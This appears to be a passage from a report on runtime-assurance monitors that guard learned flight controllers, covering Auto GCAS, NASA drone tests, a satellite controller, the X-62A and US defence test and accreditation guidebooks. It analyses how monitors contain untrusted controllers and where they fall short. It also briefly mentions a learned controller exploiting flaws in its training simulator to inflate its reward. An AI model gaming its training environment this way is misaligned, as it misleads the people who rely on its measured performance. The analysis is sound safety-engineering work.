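The record is weaker evidence of how well Auto GCAS would protect a learned controller, because human pilots rarely need it. The 34 accidents amount to fewer than three a year across the US Air Force F-16 fleet. AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of deaths in such accidents. If it therefore fails 2% of the times it is needed, the fleet would still have roughly one such crash every 20 years at its old accident rate. A learned controller that needed the system once every 10 flight hours would crash about once every 500 hours with the same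 protection.

A count of rescues also leaves out any failures of the system, and pilots sometimes help with the recovery. The first pilot whom Auto GCAS saved pulled back on the stick during the recovery and reached 7 g rather than the automatic 5 g. He levelled off 1,680 feet above the ground, about 1,300 feet higher than the system would have alone. A learned controller might not help in this way, and a simplex monitor would ignore its commands during the recovery anyway.

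The armed services are confident enough in Auto GCAS to extend it to more aircraft. The F-35 received it in 2019, and the US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Each type of aircraft still needs evidence about its own pull-up maneuver.

### Monitors on NASA drones

NASA tested a wider range of hazards on an eight-rotor drone. In *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, Ancel, Moore and colleagues describe a monitor around a commercial autopilot whose software had not been verified to the same standard as the monitor. The autopilot followed waypoints and was not a learned controller, but the monitor was likewise designed for an untrusted controller.

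The monitor checked for obstacles within 50 feet, a low battery, poor satellite navigation, a lost radio link and departure from the permitted area. It also estimated the danger to people below if the drone fell. Depending on the hazard, it could make the drone hover, fly to an assigned landing point or land at once.

On 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022, the monitor recorded what it would have done but could not act, and the team checked whether those decisions were sensible. On 54 further flights up to October 2023, the monitor could command the autopilot. A programme with a learned controller could use the same two stages. The recording flights would show how often the controller's behaviour would have triggered an intervention, before any intervention had changed that behaviour.

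The monitor responded as intended in the flights that Ancel and colleagues analyse in detail. In one flight it intervened six times, five times for virtual buildings or crowds and once for a battery that was actually low. The pilot took over after each intervention and could disconnect the monitor with a switch, so the flights did not test whether the drone could continue safely by itself.

Hazards that called for different responses remained a problem. On two flights, the drone was close to a virtual building, which called for hovering, and about to fly over a virtual crowd, which called for flying to the assigned landing point. Both times, the monitor followed its fixed priorities and chose the landing point. Flights near real buildings would have been a harder test of that choice.

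The monitor also relied on the untrusted autopilot to carry out its hover and landing commands, a weakness that matters for the second premise. If the autopilot had lost control of the drone, the monitor would have had no other way to fly it. The team says a full version needs an independent, highly assured controller, and that testing with virtual hazards was not full validation.

### A learned controller in orbit

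*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes taking a learned controller from a simple simulator into space. The team, led by the Aerospace Corporation with a member from AFRL, trained a neural network to steer a small satellite so that a sensor pointed in a required direction while its line of sight stayed at least 45 degrees from the Sun.

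The training simulator used textbook equations. The team first ran thousands of tests in simulation, then ten with the network on the satellite's type of processor and eight with a copy of its attitude control board. The processor tests exposed an error in how the software calculated pointing commands and showed that the network was issuing commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns. A simulator without the real equipment could easily miss such faults, and testing on the ground let the team resolve them before the flight test.

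In orbit, the satellite behaved much as the ground tests had predicted. Its orientation usually differed by less than 5 degrees, and the difference was largest just after big turns. The team made these comparisons after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting state, so the results measure the simulator's accuracy more than its ability to forecast a flight.

In the same flight, the satellite stayed safe but stopped meeting its pointing requirement after about 1,250 seconds, when it turned more than 30 degrees away from its required direction to avoid the Sun. A statistical watchdog fitted to simulated flights had begun to predict this decline at about 900 seconds. The warning was useful, but because the watchdog came from simulation, it would need its own evidence before anyone relied on it.

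The spacecraft paper recommends runtime assurance but leaves the performance of its own monitor to future work. Its results therefore support using a simple simulator for a small, well-understood task, but they do not show that a monitor can make up for a poor simulator.

### From a guarded test to service

Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap", in which people do not trust autonomous systems enough to test them and cannot test them enough to trust them. Independent protection can close this gap for a test flight. On the X-62A, a bad agent was likely to waste a test run rather than destroy an aircraft, and the flight produced data for correcting both the agent and the simulator. A simulator used only to prepare controllers for such flights can be less accurate than one used to show that an aircraft is safe, but it must still produce controllers good enough to justify the cost of a flight.

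The X-62A results do not transfer directly to an aircraft in service, partly because no single agent made all the flights. Even if one unchanged agent had completed 21 flights without needing a disconnection, the rule of three would still put the 95% upper bound on its disconnection rate at about one flight in seven. The real flights involved several companies' agents, and the software changed constantly. Those changes helped the programme learn, but they mean that the flights support even less about any one version and are a poor basis for approving a finished product.

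Public evidence about combat performance is also limited. Aerospace America notes that DARPA and the Air Force have not disclosed how often the agents won. Outsiders cannot tell how well the agents' success in simulated fights carried over to real ones, and a perfect safety record would not show this.

The Air Force wants to use what it learns on the X-62A in uncrewed aircraft. The Aviationist (2026) lists Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A among the aircraft that the work supports. On such an aircraft, an automatic backup has to replace the protection that a safety pilot provides on the X-62A. Before the aircraft enters service, a programme would need to fly that backup, count how often the final version of the controller triggers it, and repeat the flights against opponents who do not cooperate. In AFRL's version of Kohler's article, one of the laboratory's directors describes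 the X-62A as one part of a larger test system that includes flights of uncrewed aircraft "for final validation".

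## How test authorities have treated the argument

The US Department of Defense encourages its testers to use runtime assurance, mainly because it makes test flights safer. The department does not appear to have a rule that a system with a monitor needs less simulator validation. The closest official statement of the argument seems to be a footnote in a 2025 guidebook suggesting that a monitor may allow a less realistic simulation of the learned component it guards.

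The department's guidebooks recommend but do not require practices for developmental testing, which is meant to find problems while engineers are still designing a system. The department's manuals set binding procedures for operational testing, which establishes whether military units can use the system effectively in realistic conditions. The manuals also cover live-fire testing, which examines how well the system survives attack and how lethal its weapons are.

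### A wrapper for test flights

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) calls runtime assurance a "wrapper", a deterministic layer that encloses the autonomy being tested. When necessary, this layer can take over and bring the vehicle into a fail-safe state. The wrapper works with any algorithm that meets its interface requirements, however complex, just as the simplex proof holds for any command.

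The guidebook lists the wrapper among its methods for carrying out tests. Testers can explore more aggressive behaviour because the wrapper can recover the vehicle if something goes wrong, and they can then restart the test quickly. According to the guidebook, this broadens test coverage "without increased risk". That claim is too strong for a wrapper that sometimes fails, because more aggressive flying also creates more situations in which the wrapper has to intervene.

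The guidebook covers the drawbacks more openly. It says that determining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is "a significant challenge". The pull-up example needed only height and descent speed, but a real aircraft's boundary also depends on factors such as weight, airspeed and bank angle. The wrapper also makes the system more complex, uses computing power and requires more verification and validation.

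Some of that extra work could be considerable, because the guidebook allows the wrapper to detect anomalies with machine learning. A learned detector can be deterministic, always producing the same output for the same input, but this does not prove it detects every dangerous state. If it learned from simulated flights, the programme would also need evidence about the simulator.

The guidebook also says that records from the wrapper should help certify autonomous systems by showing that they comply with safety standards. A log of every override would be useful evidence of how often a controller needs protection. However, this certification applies to the vehicle, and the guidebook does not connect it to the accreditation of a simulator.

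The Department of Defense recommends that testers use simulation to complement live testing, not replace it. It also recommends simulators that the government owns and that are independent of the developer's goals. Testers should compare simulated results with physical tests, checking that the simulation reproduces the spread of real results as well as the average. When practical, the simulation should run the exact software that will control the vehicle.

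The guidebook describes the reality gap as particularly relevant to reinforcement learning, but its sections on simulation and runtime assurance do not suggest that a monitor would justify less validation. An independent simulator would still help, because a learned controller that exploits a flaw in its training simulator is more likely to be caught in one that a different team built from different data.

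### Lighter testing for isolated software

For a related problem, the same guidebook does allow less testing through code isolation. It advises developers to separate critical software from noncritical software so that a fault in the noncritical part cannot spread. Changes to critical modules still need comprehensive testing, while changes to noncritical ones need only "streamlined, limited" testing. Developers must also keep separate development environments for the two kinds of software.

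This is close to how the X-62A team worked, replacing agents within minutes while keeping the safety trips the same. A programme that retrained its controller every week could cite the guidance to avoid repeating every test of the flight controls and monitor. However, the guidance reduces testing of the changed software and does not change the requirements for the simulator that trained it.

It is also doubtful whether a learned controller counts as noncritical. The Department of Defense describes isolation as a way to separate safety-critical or mission-critical code from other code. A monitor could make a dogfighting controller less critical to safety, but the controller would remain critical to the mission. The guidance could therefore support shorter safety tests after retraining, but not shorter tests of how often the controller wins.

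Some testing was still necessary even for safety. Code isolation can stop a faulty network from corrupting the monitor's memory, but a retrained network can still change how often the monitor has to intervene (the demand rate), even if no fault crosses the software boundary.

### A footnote on simulation fidelity

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) comes closer to the argument. It discusses how hard it is to simulate systems that contain machine learning, and a footnote adds that a system's architecture may affect how much fidelity the simulation needs. In the footnote's example, a monitor governs a learned component, which "may permit" testers to simulate the monitor in high fidelity and the learned component in lower fidelity.

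The footnote gives no reasons, but one follows from the simplex proof. If the aircraft is safe whatever the controller commands, a test of the monitor does not need an exact copy of the controller. Testers could replace the controller with a simple program that issues the most dangerous commands it can find. They would still need to simulate the monitor in detail, because a small error in its timing could lead to a crash.

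This concession is much smaller than the argument requires. The footnote concerns simulations for testing and most naturally refers to the simulated learned component, whereas a training simulator represents the world around that component. The footnote also permits lower fidelity without mentioning validation, and a simple simulation may still need strong evidence that it is good enough for its purpose.

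A crude substitute for the network would not help to estimate mission performance either. The guidebook's main text warns that testers may miss important failures unless they run the actual software on its intended operating system and processors. A programme could therefore test the monitor with a simplified controller and use the real controller to estimate the win rate.

### What testers must check about the monitor

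The February guidebook regards runtime assurance as extra work for testers. The Department of Defense says that it can greatly improve robustness but creates new ways for the system to fail, "in addition to the original T&E challenge" of finding out how well the learned model performs. Developmental testers must verify that:

- the monitor can reliably tell in real time when the learned model is dependable;
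- control passes to the alternate controller and back in time, effectively and reliably;
- the alternate controller performs the mission adequately when it takes over;
- the components do not produce harmful behaviour when they interact;
- if a human is the alternate controller, problems such as fatigue or slow reactions do not prevent a successful takeover;
- the whole system works within the available power and cooling.

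The guidebook's requirement for the alternate controller is stricter than that of the simplex proof, which requires only that the backup keep the vehicle safe. A pull-up that saves the aircraft but abandons the attack would satisfy the proof, but whether it would satisfy the guidebook depends on what the programme counts as adequate. A programme that wants credit for its monitor should settle this early. The guidebook also advises testers to tell developers early how runtime assurance will affect cost and schedule.

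A safety-envelope monitor checks whether the backup could recover from the next state. The guidebook's monitor may instead check whether the current state was rare during learning, whether the input or output lies outside the range seen in training, or whether a tiny change in the input would sharply change the output. Designers may combine these checks with information about the vehicle's state.

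When a controller is trained in simulation, several of these questions make the safety argument depend on the training simulator again. Suppose the simulator overstates how hard the aircraft can pull up, and the controller has practised thousands of low dives there. A monitor that checks whether a situation is familiar from training would let another low dive continue, while a safety-envelope monitor with a correct plant model would stop it. A programme can therefore install a monitor that fits the guidebook's description of runtime assurance without gaining any independence from its training simulator.

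### Accreditation in the February guidebook

The Department of Defense is stricter about accreditation than its footnote might suggest. It expects verification, validation and accreditation for every simulation that testers use to create synthetic data, to test a learned model alone or to test the complete system, and the guidebook makes no exception for systems with monitors. Synthetic data here can include training data. A simulator for reinforcement learning therefore seems to qualify, since it generates the experience the controller learns from, but the guidebook leaves a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later releases.

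The guidebook says this validation is likely to be difficult and expensive. Real environments have features that the simulation's builders do not know about, and small errors in the timing of inputs can change a learned model's behaviour. Live tests usually cover only a small part of the conditions of interest. The guidebook also states that the available statistical methods cannot validate a simulation for conditions where no live data exist and the system may behave in a highly nonlinear way. Hard manoeuvring close to the ground could be one such condition.

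A runtime monitor could indirectly help validate the simulator. The September guidebook lists more aggressive test flying among the additional benefits of runtime assurance, and flights closer to the limits could produce some of the live data that validation lacks. The programme would still need as much evidence about its simulator as before, but could gather it at less risk.

The learned controller may need accreditation as well as its simulator. The Department of Defense says its general policy on models and simulations also applies to machine-learning models. As of February 2025, the armed services had not published procedures for accrediting these models. Such procedures could specify how a monitor changes the evidence needed to accredit a learned controller.

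The guidebook calls the reward function the natural measure of a reinforcement learning agent's performance, on the grounds that any better measure would also make a better reward. This advice would be risky for controllers trained in simulation, because errors in the simulator can inflate the reward and a single score can hide the difference between safety and mission success. Testers need separate figures for broken safety limits, demands on the monitor and mission success.

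### The manual that leaves out reinforcement learning

The binding procedures for AI give even less guidance on controllers like those on the X-62A. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. For now it concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known correct answers, and excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types. The department intends to update the manual when test procedures for these types mature.

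The exclusion was still in place in the summer of 2026. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, a list on the renamed Department of War's website with entries up to July 2026, shows the manual as issued in December 2024 and records no changes. The exclusion does not exempt systems trained by reinforcement learning from operational testing, which a separate instruction governs, but it leaves their testers without the detailed procedures that exist for other kinds of AI.

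Those procedures still indicate how the department might treat training simulators. The manual lets developers train on synthetic data but forbids testers to evaluate operational performance with the training data. It also requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the training data and that developers never see.

Under the same principle, a programme that uses reinforcement learning could not present its training record as evidence of combat performance. An independent test would need a different simulator or real flights, because unseen scenarios in the same simulator would contain the same flaws as the training scenarios.

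Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 also requires test organisations to support the monitoring of fielded systems, for example through automatic alerts, automatic disengagement, or a return to an earlier software version or a safer mode. The manual does not relax any other requirement in exchange for these protections. An earlier version would be a poor backup if it was trained in the same flawed simulator as the current one.

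### Which simulators need operational accreditation

When simulation supplements live data in an operational test, Manual 5000.101 refers testers to the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024), which the department's 2026 list also shows unchanged. It applies to any simulation that helps to produce official test results in place of required live data. The decisive question is therefore what the testers do with the simulator. This table applies the rule to a learned controller:

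| Use of the simulator | Does the manual apply? |
|---|---|
| Training a controller that testers then evaluate in live flights | No |
| Planning a live test whose results come from the flight | Probably not |
| Estimating the win rate against enemy aircraft that testers cannot obtain | Yes |
| Replacing required live tests of the monitor | Yes |

The manual does not cover a simulator used only for training, whether or not the aircraft has a monitor. A programme therefore already has part of the relief that the argument is meant to justify, but for a different reason. The department's general instruction on simulations could still apply to the training simulator.

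The relaxed credibility requirements no longer apply once testers rely on the simulator's results. Manual 5000.102 does not mention runtime monitors, so it does not lower the requirements for systems that have one. It also does not prevent an accreditation authority from considering the monitor when defining the simulation's intended use and acceptable uncertainty. For an operational test, that authority is the testing agency, not the developer.

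The manual requires the agency to set its criteria at the start of the process. For programmes that the Pentagon's director of operational testing oversees, accreditation must come before the official runs of the simulation unless the director approves a waiver. The Department of Defense also forbids validators to use the data that developers used to build, fit or train the simulation. If engineers tuned a flight model to 50 recorded pull-ups, they would need other pull-ups to validate it.

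### How much live data is enough

Testers must also justify the amount of live data, for example with a power analysis, which calculates how likely a test is to reveal an error of a given size. Suppose a simulator predicts that an aircraft will win 90% of the fights it starts on the offensive. The testers plan 40 live fights and will reject the prediction if the aircraft wins fewer than 33. If the prediction is right, they have about a 4% chance of rejecting it. If the real win rate is 75%, they have about an 82% chance of detecting the error. With 20 fights and a similar risk of a mistaken rejection, the chance of detecting it drops to about 59%.

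A monitor makes the live fights safer to fly. Because it may interrupt some of them, the testers have to include it in both the simulation and the aircraft. Even with a monitor, they still have only 40 fights, all from one starting position and against one kind of opponent.

More simulated fights cannot make up for missing live ones. The manual separates statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as samples accumulate, from systematic uncertainty, which comes from a constant error and does not shrink. A million simulated fights would make the statistical uncertainty in the win rate tiny, but the estimate would still be too high if the simulated opponent were too easy to beat.

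Where there are no live data for part of a simulation's operating range, the Department of Defense allows other methods, such as expert review, comparison with a more detailed model, or analysis of how sensitive the results are to each input. It warns that the lack of data may prevent accreditation for that part of the range. Testers can sometimes use physical laws to justify extending results beyond the tested conditions, if they understand the simulation's limitations and quantify the uncertainty.

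This provision favours the monitor's plant model over a simulated battle, because physics governs a pull-up much more tightly than it governs an enemy pilot's choices. Another method in the manual also favours the plant model. It breaks a simulation into parts and validates each part and the connections between them. Engineers could measure the delay, the sensor errors and the strength of the pull-up separately, then fly some complete recoveries to check how they combine. In a simulated dogfight, the most important part may be the opponent, and the programme may have no live data on it.

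### Airworthiness and civil standards

Airworthiness authorities decide whether an aircraft is safe to fly, the question a flight-safety monitor addresses most directly. The Department of Defense notes that runtime assurance affects the testing behind airworthiness, system safety and cybersecurity certifications, but does not say that it makes any of them easier to obtain. Rowanhill and colleagues' analysis of military airworthiness criteria shows how an applicant might argue the case, but it is not a ruling by an authority.

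In civil aviation, standard F3269 from the standards body ASTM International covers the use of runtime assurance to bound the behaviour of aircraft systems with complex functions. Like the research that NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration sought, the standard concerns functions on board the aircraft. An applicant who wanted to present less evidence for a training simulator would still have to show that the simulator could affect safety only through the monitored controller.

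### From a test flight to a fielded weapon

An airworthy aircraft may still not be acceptable as a weapon. DoD Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapon systems, is meant to prevent unintended engagements and loss of effective control, and to let commanders exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. According to the Department of Defense's February guidebook, a panel reviews an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and another review takes place before fielding.

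The first review checks, among other things, that the design accounts for risk to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must also finish an engagement within a time frame that fits the commander's intent. If it can't, it must obtain further orders or break off. A monitor could easily enforce a time limit by blocking weapon release after, say, 20 minutes without new orders. Protecting people who are not targets is much harder, because the monitor would have to recognise them.

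The directive also requires plans for testing under realistic conditions, including possible action by an adversary, that are "sufficient to the potential consequences of unintended engagements". This matches the argument's fourth premise, that evidence should be proportionate to what depends on it. For target selection, the principle calls for more evidence, because an unintended attack can have catastrophic consequences and a monitor that enforces only an altitude floor and a geofence does nothing to prevent one inside the permitted area.

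The review before fielding checks that this testing was adequate and complete. It also requires a demonstration that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour found in service. An independent monitor would help because it would keep enforcing the same flight limits while the controller changed. But each correction could change how the aircraft chooses targets or fights, and the programme would need new evidence about both.

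An aircraft has to meet a lower standard to fly a test than to be fielded. On the X-62A, the testers had to be confident that the trips, the safety pilot and the test range would contain a bad agent. They did not have to know whether the agent would win, since they were flying partly to find out. Before the aircraft is fielded, uncertainty about its mission performance has to be small enough for a commander to rely on it, and the protection has to work without a test crew.

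The September guidebook describes a route between the two, called task-based certification. An authority could certify an autonomous system for limited operations and specific tasks, then add more as evidence accumulates. The Department of Defense compares this with the way human operators earn qualifications as their training progresses.

A monitor would be most useful at the start of such a sequence. An aircraft might first qualify to fly between two points inside a geofence, where a safety envelope covers the main hazards well. Formation flying could follow once testers had checked that the monitor prevented collisions with a cooperative leader. Qualification for air combat would come much later and would need evidence about opponents, sensors and targets. The programme would depend on accredited simulations for that evidence wherever it could not fly enough realistic fights.
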